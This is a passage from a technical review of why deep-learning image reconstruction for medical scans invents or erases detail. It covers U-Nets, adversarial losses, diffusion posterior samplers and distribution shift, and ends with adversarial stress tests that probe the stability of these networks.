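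Limited training data cause a different kind of sharp error. Usually no two measurements in a training set are identical, so the network has only one true image to average for each. A flexible network can therefore bring its training error close to zero by reproducing every training image in full detail. Its outputs for new measurements then depend on how it fills the gaps between the old ones. Suppose the two-pixel scanner has a little noise, and the training set contains a healthy patient with a reading of 10.01 and a patient with the lesion whose reading is 9.98. A network that reproduces both images exactly will show a new patient with a reading of 9.98 as (9, 1), the image with the lesion. But the odds are still nine to one that this patient is healthy, because a healthy patient is just as likely to produce that reading as a patient with the lesion.

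Arndt and colleagues prove that if a network is not flexible enough to match m(y) everywhere, training minimises the average of ‖f(y) − m(y)‖², which weights each squared error by how often its measurement occurs. They study invertible networks, but the proof holds for any set of functions, including U-Nets. An error of norm 10 on one scan in a thousand adds 0.1 to the loss, as much as an error of norm 0.32 on every scan. Training will therefore leave a large error on an unusual patient's scan if this makes the common scans even slightly better. The network may then treat the unusual scan as a common one and return clean, ordinary-looking anatomy.

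### Adversarial losses and the share of tumours

An adversarial loss compares the generator's outputs with a collection of real images, called targets. In the basic version, the discriminator sees only outputs and targets, not inputs, so the loss does not measure whether an output matches the patient it came from. The loss is optimal when the outputs and targets have the same distribution, including how often each feature occurs. If half of the input images show a tumour but none of the targets do, the generator can match the targets only by removing every tumour. More generally, if a share s of the inputs and a share q of the targets have tumours, the generator must add or remove a tumour in at least a share |s − q| of the images to match the targets.

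Cohen and colleagues tested the effect by converting FLAIR brain images into T1 images, two kinds of MRI that show the same tissue with different contrast. They took 1,700 slices from a synthetic public dataset, half of them with tumours, and set aside 300 for testing. They trained 33 networks, one for each combination of three losses and 11 training sets in which the share of tumour images rose from 0% to 100%. A separate network, used in place of a doctor, classified each converted image as showing a tumour or not. It classified 80% of the test images correctly.

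The clearest bias came from CycleGAN, an adversarial method that needs no matched pairs of images. It trains a second network to convert each output back and penalises any difference from the original. Half of the FLAIR training images always showed tumours, while the share among the T1 training images varied. As that share rose, the classifier found tumours in more of the converted test images, both from healthy slices and from slices with tumours. The conversion back to FLAIR does not prevent this, because the first network can encode the information needed to recover the original in details too faint to see.

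The other two losses used matched pairs. In one, the discriminator received the FLAIR image alongside the T1 image, so it could in principle reject a tumour that did not belong to the patient. The classifier's results varied less with this loss than with CycleGAN, but the pixel error still varied with the share of tumours in the training set. With both adversarial losses, a tumour in the converted image tended to be larger when tumours were more common in the training set, even in cases that the classifier always labelled correctly.

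Networks trained only on the absolute difference between pixels were the least biased. They failed mainly when the test image had a tumour and none of the training images did. When every training image had a tumour, they still converted healthy slices well. Cohen and colleagues believe this is because a slice with a tumour also contains healthy tissue to learn from.

Some of CycleGAN's greater bias may come from its data rather than its loss, because the share of tumours differed between its two image types but was always equal in the paired experiments. A lack of information in the FLAIR images cannot explain the false and missing tumours, since the networks trained on pixel differences recovered the tumours from the same images. An undersampled scan may not show whether there is a tumour, in which case the data constrain the generator even less.

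A later review of cancer imaging, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), also says that paired training is more stable but probably still produced some hallucinations. It suggests that a discriminator may learn to tell real images from generated ones by a feature, such as a tumour, that is more common in one set. For images in which experts have marked the tumours, the review proposes adding a loss that compares the output with the true image inside the marked areas.

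Even an unbiased adversarial network would invent some details. If the discriminator sees each image together with its measurement, the ideal generator draws samples from the posterior. Adler and Öktem trained a network of this kind on their low-dose CT data, feeding it random numbers so it could produce different images from the same scan. With a standard discriminator, the generator ignored the random numbers, so they designed one that prevents this. The resulting images looked real to an untrained eye, but some showed white blobs in the liver that resembled blood vessels. Adler and Öktem trace the blobs to training patients who had received a contrast agent, which makes vessels appear bright. As in the two-pixel example, posterior samples have twice the smallest possible squared error. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) proves that giving a sampler the posterior average in place of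 the measurement does not reduce this error.

### What the measurement steps can correct

A U-Net that cleans up a crude image can also make errors in the part of the image that the scanner recorded. The crude image still contains the recorded information, and Adler and Öktem note that, in theory, a network with unlimited training data loses nothing by starting from it. But a plain U-Net does not compare its output with the measurements, so its later layers can weaken a recorded detail or replace it with a more typical one, and no step restores it.

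Unrolled networks restore recorded details only as far as the scanner's sensitivity allows. If an image contains a false component of size e along a direction that the scanner records with gain g, then without noise, a measurement step of size η reduces the component to (1 − ηg²)e. When η = 1, a single step removes the component entirely if the gain is 1, but removes only 1% of it if the gain is 0.1, so about 90% remains after ten steps. If the gain is zero, the steps have no effect.

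The learned clean-up steps can also reintroduce errors. In the version that Heckel and colleagues describe, each stage adds its convolutional network's output at the same time as the measurement correction, so no later step corrects the last network output against the measurements. Designers can avoid this by ending with a projection that forces the image to match the data. Bhadra and colleagues point out that such constraints can correct errors in the measured component, so the prior's influence has to be looked for in the null-space component. In that component, an unrolled network and a U-Net trained on squared error have the same target, the posterior average, and can miss it for the same reasons.

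### Does the U shape itself cause hallucinations?

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, argue from approximation theory, the study of how closely one family of functions can imitate another, that U-shaped networks are prone to hallucinate. They treat reconstruction as a fixed rule that turns each degraded image into one correct image, and ask how well a U-shaped network with L layers and K adjustable parameters can imitate it. For images with t pixels, they prove that some such network has a largest pixel error of at most

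C₁ω(2/m) + C₂/m + C₃t³ / (LK log(K/L))^{1/t},

where m + 1 is the number of pixels along each side and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The function ω(2/m) is the most that the brightness of the original scene can change over a distance of 2/m. The first two terms therefore describe what is lost by dividing a continuous scene into pixels, and the third describes the limited size of the network. A second theorem gives a lower bound. However well engineers choose the parameters, there is some scene on which the error is at least a constant times (tK²L log(tK²))^{−1/t}.

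The proofs assume that similar inputs have similar correct outputs, and the upper bound also assumes that brightness in the output changes at a limited rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption fails for ill-posed problems, in which very different images can produce nearly the same data. They argue that regularisation, which uses a prior to choose among these images, makes the assumption hold again. The theory therefore covers errors that a network makes even when each input has only one right answer, but not errors in details that the data leave undecided, as in the two-pixel example.

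It also does little to explain the role of the U shape. In their proofs, Li and colleagues define the network without the links between matching scales that are a hallmark of the U-Net, on the grounds that an equivalent network without them always exists. They add that the results may extend to transformers, a different type of network. The bounds are also too loose to compare real networks. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, t is 4,096, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the third term by about 0.02%. A large pixel error doesn't have to look realistic, either. To link error to hallucination, Li and colleagues assume that the network already hallucinates in part of the image.

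The U shape alone does not explain the hallucinations in their experiments either. They trained three networks to sharpen blurred galaxy images, all of which they class as U-shaped: a U-Net with 7.8 million parameters; SUNet, which uses transformer blocks and has 99 million; and Learnlets, which uses learned filters and has only 21,673. The U-Net trained on squared error produced distinct false textures, while the other two showed no noticeable hallucinations. Network size does not explain the difference, because those two were the largest and the smallest. These results do not contradict the theorems, because the upper bound describes the best network that exists, and training may not find it.

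Networks with similar accuracy can hallucinate to different degrees. Learnlets had about the same mean squared error as the U-Net but did much better on Li and colleagues' hallucination score, which counts only errors that exceed a network's calibrated error bars. Squared error doesn't distinguish many small errors from one large one. An error of 0.1 in each of 100 pixels and an error of 1 in a single pixel both produce squared errors that add up to 1, although the first may look like faint noise and the second like a star.

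The U-Net's hallucination score also rose after a certain point in training, even as its training loss kept falling. The same happened to SUNet after about 200 passes through the training data, while Learnlets stayed stable for the 300 passes that Li and colleagues plotted. This pattern fits the account that a flexible network gradually reproduces its training images in full detail, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

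### When the patients differ from the training images

A learned prior describes the people and scanners in the training set. Because the network's weights are fixed after training, it fills in the same averages even when the people or scanners change. In the formula for a single component, the average output for a patient with value x is wx + (1 − w)μ, so the average error is (1 − w)(μ − x). If the data determine the component well, with w = 0.99, the average error is only 1% of the difference between the patient's value and the training average μ. If the scanner does not record the component, w = 0 and the average error is the full difference.

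Suppose a clinic uses the two-pixel scanner and half of its patients have the lesion. The posterior average there is (7, 3), but a network trained where the share was 10% still returns (5.4, 4.6), and the error again cannot be detected from the measurements. A shift between the training data and the patients scanned can also change which details occur together. A child's brain, or one with a part removed by surgery, may have the same broad outline as many adult brains but differ in the details that usually accompany it.

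Bhadra and colleagues tested a shift of this kind by training a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images, using simulated single-coil MRI scans with a third of the usual data. They tested it on 69 adult images and 69 images from a study of epilepsy surgery in children, taken on different scanners. In one of the children's images, the U-Net produced distinct false structures, which the hallucination map placed in the null space. In the regions that such maps flagged, the U-Net's median SSIM (a measure of similarity to the true image, with a maximum of 1) was 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for children.

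They also ran deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to each scan separately. It used the same architecture as the U-Net but did not produce these false structures, which suggests that the training images caused them. However, deep image prior also differs from the U-Net in that it fits the measured data directly. The test cannot separate the effect of the children's anatomy from that of the different scanners.

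### False structure without training data

Methods that don't learn from data also make errors in the null space. Total variation, a common hand-written penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours flat areas with clear edges. Bhadra and colleagues found that, on the adult scans, total variation smoothed away fine structures that the U-Net recovered, and the U-Net had fewer null-space errors overall. On the children's scans, the U-Net lost most of this advantage.

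Total variation can also add false structure. A gradual rise in brightness through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same penalty as a sudden step through 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4, because both rise by 4. The penalty therefore does not favor gradual shading over steps, and suppressing noise can break the shading into flat patches with false edges between them. An incorrect forward operator can also cause the same error in every method. In one adult scan, noise that the forward operator did not account for created the same false structure in all three reconstructions. Under Bhadra and colleagues' definition this structure is not a hallucination, although a radiologist would still see it in the image.

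Methods that use hand-written priors and networks trained on scans usually make errors that look different. Adler and Öktem drew random images from several hand-written priors, and none resembled a CT scan of a person, because such priors describe only general properties such as roughness. A method based on them has no information about what a blood vessel or a fold of the brain looks like, so its false structures tend to be patches, streaks or missing texture, which an experienced reader may recognise. A network trained on thousands of scans can produce a false vessel with the right width, brightness and texture. The difference is smaller when a method removes real detail, since the tissue left where total variation has smoothed away a faint lesion can look just as normal as the tissue a network has put in a lesion's place.

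## How diffusion models come to invent or erase detail

A diffusion model returns one possible image instead of an average of many, so its mistakes are usually sharp. They have three main causes. Several different images may fit the scan data, in which case even a perfect sampler often returns the wrong one. The software may use the measurements only approximately and therefore sample from the wrong posterior. Or the network may have learned a prior that is wrong for this patient or for images that fall between its training examples. Better algorithms and training can reduce errors from the last two causes, but only better measurements can resolve an ambiguous scan.

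### From noise to an image

During training, the software mixes each clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise n:

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) n.

The number a_t falls from 1, which leaves the image clean, to almost 0, which leaves only noise. The network learns to predict the noise from x_t, and since the loss is squared error, its best answer is again an average. Removing the predicted noise and rescaling gives m(x_t), the average of all clean images that could have led to x_t, weighted by their probabilities. Tweedie's formula links this average to the score s(x_t) of the noisy images:

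m(x_t) = (x_t + (1 − a_t) s(x_t)) / √a_t.

To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a little way towards m(x_t), usually adding some fresh noise each time. In the two-pixel example, the average at the start is (5.4, 4.6), which lies between healthy tissue, (5, 5), and the lesion, (9, 1). As the noise falls, x_t by chance comes to resemble one candidate slightly more than the other. The average then shifts towards that candidate, and the next steps move x_t closer to it. Although the steps follow blurred averages, each run ends at a sharp image, which is (5, 5) in about nine runs out of ten and (9, 1) in the other.

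To reconstruct a scan, the software adds a measurement term to this prior score:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

The network supplies the prior term. The measurement term depends on how well the data fit each clean image that x_t might still become:

p(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | x_t) dx₀.

Estimating this integral directly would mean generating many clean images for every noisy one, with a separate run of the denoising process for each, so most solvers approximate it. The two-pixel scan needs no approximation because both candidates fit the reading equally well, so the measurement term is zero at every step.

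### What a perfect sampler gets wrong

If the software computes both terms exactly, its output and the true image are independent draws from the same posterior. For any posterior, the output's expected squared error is therefore twice that of the posterior average. In the two-pixel example, it is 5.76 instead of 2.88. This doubling lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error, by about 3 decibels.

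This extra error comes from making reconstructions realistic. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli define realism by how well an ideal judge could tell reconstructions from real images, given equal numbers of both. The judge's best success rate is ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap). They prove that there is a limit to how accurate and realistic reconstructions can be at the same time. Near that limit, a designer can improve one only by worsening the other, whichever measure of error the designer uses.

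For the two-pixel scan, the judge would recognise every averaged image, because no patient has (5.4, 4.6). It would do no better than chance against the sampler. It would be right 55% of the time against the rule that always returns the most likely image, (5, 5), because only real images show a lesion. That rule's images look almost perfectly realistic even though they miss every lesion, so realism is a poor test for erased detail when the detail is rare.

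Designers can also choose a compromise. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) proves that, for squared error and a particular distance between distributions, the best compromises lie on a straight line between the two extremes. In the two-pixel example, an equal blend of the average and the sampler's output gives (5.2, 4.8) or (7.2, 2.8). The expected error is 3.60, but a false lesion still appears at 55% of a real one's contrast.

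Reconstructions can be perfectly realistic with less than twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean. Suppose that half of all patients have a bright spot of value 1, the others have 0, and a noisy reading is correct three times in four. The posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.1875, and a posterior sampler has 0.375. Using the reading itself as the output gives 0.25. One in four of these outputs is wrong, but half of them show the spot, as half of the patients do, so the images as a group are perfectly realistic.

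Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, use a stricter definition, under which the outputs must look right for each measurement separately. Believing the reading would fail this test, because it always gives the same answer for the same data. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, which describes how widely the error spreads:

N(X | Y) = (1 / 2πe) exp(2h(X | Y) / d),

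where h(X | Y) is the entropy of the true image given the data and d is the number of pixels. They call this quantity the inherent uncertainty of the problem, and prove that the error of a perfectly realistic method has at least twice as much. For example, if a pixel's values have a variance of 1 across patients and the noise also has a variance of 1, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, and perfect realism raises it to 1.0.

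In experiments on enlarging photographs and filling in missing parts, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues found that more realistic methods produced more hallucinations and larger errors. The researchers advise designers to consider putting safety ahead of visual quality. This matters less for scans with very little uncertainty, because doubling that uncertainty would still leave it very small.

### Approximate use of the measurements

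Diffusion posterior sampling, or DPS, is among the most popular solvers. It takes an ordinary denoising step to an image x′_{t−1} and then corrects it:

x_{t−1} = x′_{t−1} − ζ_t ∇ ‖A m(x_t) − y‖,

where the gradient is taken with respect to x_t. The correction involves two shortcuts. DPS compares the data with the single average m(x_t) instead of with all the clean images that x_t might become. It also uses a hand-tuned weight, ζ_t, where the exact formula would use the known noise level.

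Comparing only the average image with the data can hide a mismatch. Suppose the two-pixel scanner has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the training set has equal numbers of small healthy patients, (4, 4), large healthy patients, (6, 6), and patients with a lesion, (9, 1). If the reading is 10, the posterior probability of a lesion is 99.9%, because the healthy images would give readings of 8 and 12 without noise. At the start, when x_t is pure noise, the average of the three images is (6.33, 3.67), which also adds up to 10. DPS therefore applies no correction, although the exact measurement term would already move the image towards (9, 1).

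If x_t then drifts towards (4, 4) by chance, the predicted reading falls below 10. DPS adjusts x_t to raise it, but the adjustment points more directly towards (6, 6) than towards the lesion. Once m(x_t) has settled on one image, small changes to x_t hardly affect it, so the correction almost vanishes. The patient with the lesion may end up with a healthy-looking image. Unlike the errors of a perfect sampler, such an image contradicts the data, so comparing it with the measurements could expose the error.

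Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, studied these errors on small test problems with known answers. If the prior is a finite list of images, the posterior at every noise level is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so they could compute it directly. They compared it with the output of DPS and two solvers, ΠGDM and TMPD, that approximate the distribution of possible clean images with a Gaussian. A Gaussian has a spread as well as an average, but it would not help at the start of the example above, because the correction still depends on the mismatch between the average and the data.

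Burns and Fridovich-Keil gave every solver the true score of the prior, so the network's training could not have caused the errors. In their linear tests, the prior had several separate clusters, but the measurement was informative enough to leave only one. ΠGDM and TMPD still produced some images from clusters that the data had ruled out. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to an overestimated spread, which lets some samples drift so far from the images that fit the data that the prior determines where they end up. DPS ended with roughly the right average but the wrong spread.

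With non-linear forward operators, DPS missed some possible images and gave others the wrong probability. (CT is non-linear if y is the raw X-ray intensity, which falls exponentially with the amount of absorbing tissue.) Increasing ζ gives the data more weight relative to the prior. Tuning it fixed only some failures, and too large a value could make every sample converge to the same wrong answer. Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn that such a solver may reconstruct a tumour-free image from MRI measurements of a tumour, and that a person could hardly notice the error because k-space data are not readable by eye. They did not test this on scans.

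DPS may not behave like a sampler. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with StableSR, a diffusion model trained specifically for enlargement, on enlarging photographs eightfold to 512 by 512 pixels. With most values of ζ, DPS's score was further from StableSR's than a score that ignored the measurement was. A valid score also averages zero, but DPS's averaged about 5.9 at the setting that gave the best images, compared with about 0.4 for StableSR. A much smaller ζ brought DPS's average down to about 0.4, but the images were poor.

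When Xu and colleagues drew 50 images from the same input, those from DPS varied much less than those from StableSR. They conclude that DPS is closer to a search for the most probable image than to sampling. StableSR is only a stand-in for the true posterior, so we cannot tell from this comparison exactly how much variety is missing. But if they are right, DPS would tend to return (5, 5) for every patient in the original two-pixel example, and repeated runs would give similar results even when the patient had a lesion.

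These errors are not inherent to diffusion models. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) presents a solver for linear scanners that treats each independent component of the image separately. Where the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the solver adds noise to the data to match the current step, then follows the data. Elsewhere it relies mainly on the prior. The paper proves that the samples approach the correct posterior. Other methods are exact in the limit but slow, because they run the denoising process many times. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) aims to speed these up by training a network that does each run in one step.

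Engineers can also train a network on pairs of images and measurements so that it learns the posterior score directly. This avoids the approximation, but Burns and Fridovich-Keil note that the network needs retraining whenever the forward operator changes. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) provides test problems for measuring the error that the approximations alone cause. These problems include reference samples from the correct posterior and use ideal denoisers instead of trained networks.

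### Wrong priors and gaps between training images

If the prior is wrong, even an exact solver samples from the wrong posterior. In the earlier example of a clinic where half of the patients have the two-pixel lesion, a sampler trained on data in which 10% had it would miss about 45 of the 50 lesions in 100 patients and invent about 5. A sampler with the right prior would miss about 25 and invent about 25. Both make about 50 errors in this example, but the wrong prior leads to more missed lesions and fewer invented ones.

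The learned prior can also misrepresent the training population itself. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. When they drew 100 million samples, some fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. Such samples were rarer when there was more training data, when there were more denoising steps and when the clusters were further apart. In a two-dimensional grid of clusters, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

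Between two separate clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing towards one to pointing towards the other. A neural network learns a smoother version, so some samples stop in between, which Aithal and colleagues call mode interpolation. When they used the true score instead of the learned one, these samples disappeared. The failures that Burns and Fridovich-Keil found, by contrast, occurred even with the true score. The two problems may reinforce each other, because approximate solvers can pass through noisy images that are very improbable under the prior, and the network has had little training on such images.

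The results may not look like a blend. Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on simple pictures with three columns, where the first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated ones did. In the network's internal representation, pictures with two squares lay between pictures with one square at the top and pictures with one at the bottom. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands likewise produced sharp images of hands with missing or extra fingers.

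These models generated images without any measurements. In a reconstruction, the measurements can correct an in-between image if they distinguish it from the real alternatives. In the two-pixel example, the in-between image is (7, 3), a half-strength lesion that no patient has. The measurement does not rule it out, because its pixels also add up to 10.

Aithal and colleagues propose using continued changes in the predicted clean image late in denoising as a warning sign. With a threshold on this variation, they removed 95% of the faulty shape pictures and kept 95% of the good ones. For hands, the figures were 80% and 81%, based on about 130 images they labelled by eye. The method is meant to detect images that fall outside the training data, so it is unlikely to help when the sampler settles firmly on an ordinary healthy image for a patient with a lesion.

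### Making the prior step more cautious

Jin and colleagues distinguish visible artefacts (Type I) from plausible but false details (Type II), and trace both to a single step of the solver. In that step, the prior update changes the image first, and the measurement correction follows. The prior update introduces the false content, and the correction removes it only if the data constrain that part of the image.

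Their remedy, Robust Prior Update (RPU), changes the proposal and leaves the rule for the measurement correction as it was. At each step, the software

- works out the direction in which the prior would move the current image;
- takes a small trial step the opposite way, scaled to the random variation of a normal denoising step;
- asks the network for its proposed change from that trial point;
- applies this change to the original image, and uses the same network output to estimate the clean image for the measurement correction.

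The idea is that a change is less trustworthy if it depends on the exact starting point than if the network also produces it when starting slightly further back.

Jin and colleagues added RPU to DPS and tested it on 1,000 photographs of faces for each of three tasks. PSNR improved most when the task was to fill in a missing square about 128 pixels wide in images of 256 by 256. It rose from 19.72 to 20.40 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about 14% lower. However, FID, which measures how much a set of images differs from real ones, worsened from 45.44 to 50.35. In the other two tasks, which involved removing different kinds of blur, PSNR rose by only 0.13 decibels and FID also worsened.

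Three readers compared the results without knowing which method had produced which image.

| Task (1,000 images each) | Truth shown to readers | Majority preferred RPU | Majority preferred DPS | No majority for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, missing square | No | 68 | 6 | 926 |
| Faces, missing square | Yes | 102 | 10 | 888 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | No | 7 | 6 | 987 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | Yes | 25 | 4 | 971 |
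| Faces, motion blur | No | 2 | 4 | 994 |
| Faces, motion blur | Yes | 23 | 5 | 972 |

Jin and colleagues report that, excluding 926 ties, readers preferred RPU in 91.9% of the blind comparisons for the missing square. For the blurred faces, RPU had a clear advantage only when readers could see the true image, which would be expected if the remaining errors were mostly plausible details. On ImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs, readers expressed too few preferences to show a reliable difference.

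RPU could lower error and worsen realism simply by moving the output towards the average. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that its images can look slightly smoother. The reader preferences suggest that it removes some false details as well, but nobody counted those details, and the tests did not include medical scans.

### Evidence from medical scans

There is little direct evidence on patients. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, using labels from titles, abstracts and index terms. Of the studies on generative methods, 39% were linked to hallucination and only 11.3% recorded an assessment by expert readers. For self-supervised methods, which learn without full-quality reference images, the figures were 47% and 0%. These percentages reflect what researchers wrote about and tested, not how often the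 methods fail.

Xia and colleagues show a PET scan in which an AI denoiser created false lesions. Experts often disagree about real cases, so Kim and colleagues deliberately produced hallucinated images in which the location and type of each error were known. These images are useful for testing detectors, but neither they nor the PET example shows how common such errors are in practice.

*Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) counted both lost and invented lesions in a related task. It used brain scans of 29 people with 2,597 lesions that experts had outlined by hand. Software sharpened coarse 5 mm versions of the scans, and an automatic program then searched the results for lesions. The main error was losing small lesions, while false lesions were few at every size. The learned methods lost fewer small lesions than simple interpolation did.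 One of them, INR, produced few false lesions but inflated the total lesion volume to 54% above the experts' figure, so counting lesions alone would have missed most of its error. INR is not a diffusion model, and the balance between lost and invented lesions could be different for a diffusion model.

### Several images instead of one

The strongest argument for diffusion models is that they can show different images that fit the same scan data. For the original two-pixel scan, repeated runs of a correct sampler return both the healthy image and the one with the lesion, whereas a U-Net returns an average that doesn't reveal the two possibilities. A doctor who sees both images might order another scan.

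The samples can also be averaged. The mean of k independent samples has an expected squared error of 2.88 × (1 + 1/k), which is 3.17 for ten samples, 10% above the minimum. The higher error of a single sample is therefore a reason not to rely on one run, but not a reason to avoid diffusion models. There is no comparable way to recover the separate images from a U-Net's average.

This advantage depends on an accurate posterior. Ten runs of a perfect sampler on the two-pixel scan would have a 65% chance of producing at least one image that shows the lesion. A solver that in effect searches for the most probable image, as Xu and colleagues believe DPS does, could return (5, 5) all ten times.

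## Stress-testing a network before it is used

Many of the failures described so far occur only on unusual data, so a good average score on ordinary test images can hide them. A developer or hospital can try to provoke these failures before using the network. The tester takes a full-quality image, simulates the scan, changes one thing, and compares the network's output with the known image. The change can be a tiny perturbation of the data, random noise, a small added detail, a different number of samples, or images from another scanner or group of patients.

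### Searching for the worst small perturbation

In the harshest test, a computer searches for the small change e to the data that does the most damage:

maximise ‖f(y + e) − x‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η.

Here f is the network, x is the true image, y = Ax is its noise-free measurement, and η is the largest allowed size of the change e. The search starts from a random e. At each step, the computer calculates how the error depends on every measurement, moves e in a direction that increases the error, and shrinks e if its size exceeds η. Machine-learning researchers call the result an adversarial perturbation.

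In the two-pixel example, the network that reproduced its training images exactly would fail this test. It returned (5, 5) for a reading of 10.01 and (9, 1) for a reading of 9.98, so a change of 0.03 in the reading moved its output by 5.66, almost 190 times as much.

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019; published in *PNAS* in 2020) brought the problem to wide attention. Antun and colleagues tested six networks in three ways: with tiny perturbations, with small visible additions to the image, and with changes in the number of samples. AUTOMAP, DAGAN and Deep MRI reconstructed single-coil MRI from 60%, 20% and 33% of the data, respectively, and MRI-VN used 15% of the data from 15 coils. The two CT networks, Ell 50 and Med 50, shared one design and used 50 viewing angles, but Ell 50 was trained only on pictures of ellipses and Med 50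 on medical scans.

For the first test, they looked for a small change r to the image itself by maximising

½‖f(A(x + r)) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²,

where the weight λ penalises large changes. They climbed towards a maximum by gradient ascent and stopped early when they wanted a weaker perturbation. With Deep MRI, a change too faint to see produced false features that a doctor could not easily dismiss as artefacts, while a larger one produced distortions that a doctor would reject. With AUTOMAP, the perturbations and the resulting damage both looked like ordinary noise. A small heart symbol that the researchers had drawn on the brain scan faded and then vanished as the perturbation grew. MRI-VN and Med 50 also produced severe artefacts, although Med 50 was less sensitive.

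As a control, Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed data to a classical compressed-sensing method, whose images barely changed. They concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods".

### The replies

That comparison was one-sided, because the perturbations targeted only the networks. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, designed separate perturbations for each of four methods, using ten knee images at an acceleration factor of 4:

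- a U-Net;
- the end-to-end variational network (VarNet), an unrolled network that also estimates the coil sensitivities;
- ConvDecoder, which fits an untrained network to each scan;
- ℓ1 minimisation, a classical form of compressed sensing.

Each of the four methods was vulnerable to the perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on ℓ1 minimisation, as Antun and colleagues would have expected, but those designed for ℓ1 minimisation also had only a mild effect on the U-Net. Darestani and colleagues do not rank the methods, because a search may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another.

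In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total variation, which has proven error bounds under suitable conditions. To attack total variation, they wrote out its repeated calculations as one long chain so that a computer could trace each measurement's effect. The table gives their results for 30 fastMRI knee images, simulated with about 17% of k-space. Errors are percentages of the true image's norm, and the noise is 2.5% of the norm of the data. Tiramisu is a more densely connected relative of the U-Net, and ItNet is an unrolled network.

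| Method | No added noise | Random noise | Worst perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39 | 8.65 | 12.96 |
| U-Net | 8.18 | 8.27 | 9.84 |
| Tiramisu | 7.97 | 8.07 | 10.16 |
| ItNet | 7.08 | 7.22 | 9.20 |

The worst perturbations added 4.6 percentage points to the error of total variation and 1.7 to 2.2 points to the errors of the networks. The methods performed more similarly on simulated MRI scans of random ellipses, where the error at 8% worst-case noise was 20.7% for total variation, 20.4% for the U-Net and 19.0% for ItNet.

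The networks still produced small, false vessel-like shapes in the fat around the knee and extra ellipses in the simulated images. Genzel and colleagues also used total variation to reconstruct the data they had perturbed to mislead ItNet, and the same ellipses appeared. The perturbation had in effect added an ellipse to the measurements, so the error was not specific to the network.

Genzel and colleagues suggest that training without noise may make networks unstable, and note that Antun and colleagues' networks did not seem to account for noise in training. The same problem can arise by accident with real scans, because engineers usually compute the reference image from a full scan and then delete part of the same data to imitate a fast scan. The remaining data and the reference image then contain the same noise, so they agree exactly and the network learns to treat every small variation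 in the data as real. When Genzel and colleagues trained ItNet on handwritten digits without extra noise, its error rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise. Adding fresh random noise during training prevented this, but the method does not always work. AUTOMAP had also been trained on noisy data, and Antun and colleagues still found perturbations that ruined its images.

### Drawing a false line on purpose

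Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to insert a chosen false structure. They drew a short white line in the centre of a network's normal reconstruction f(z), where z is the k-space data, and used the result as a target t. They then looked for a perturbation δ that minimises

(mean of |f(z + δ) − t|² on the line) + (mean of |f(z + δ) − f(z)|² elsewhere).

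Buğday and colleagues attacked existing U-Net and VarNet models using fastMRI knee and brain data. They searched for the perturbation δ in 150 steps of 10⁻⁷ each, with no entry of δ allowed to exceed 10⁻⁶ in size. The first term of the search's objective favours drawing the line, and the second favours leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The table compares images before and after the perturbation, first for the crude zero-filled images and then for the networks' outputs. NRMSE is the root-mean-square difference relative to the overall magnitude of the image.

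| Network and data | PSNR, zero-filled | PSNR, output | NRMSE, output | SSIM, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.60 | 34.24 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.35 | 28.48 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.72 | 26.00 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 | 31.70 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 | 41.72 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

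The zero-filled images hardly changed, with an NRMSE of 0.01 to 0.02, but the outputs changed much more. The researchers inspected the outputs by eye and found false folds in brain images and altered joints in knee images, often well away from the line. They did not count how many outputs contained a false structure. They take the final value of the objective, usually 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. But this value depends on the images' brightness scale, and an output that closely matched its target would not have an NRMSE of 0.76.

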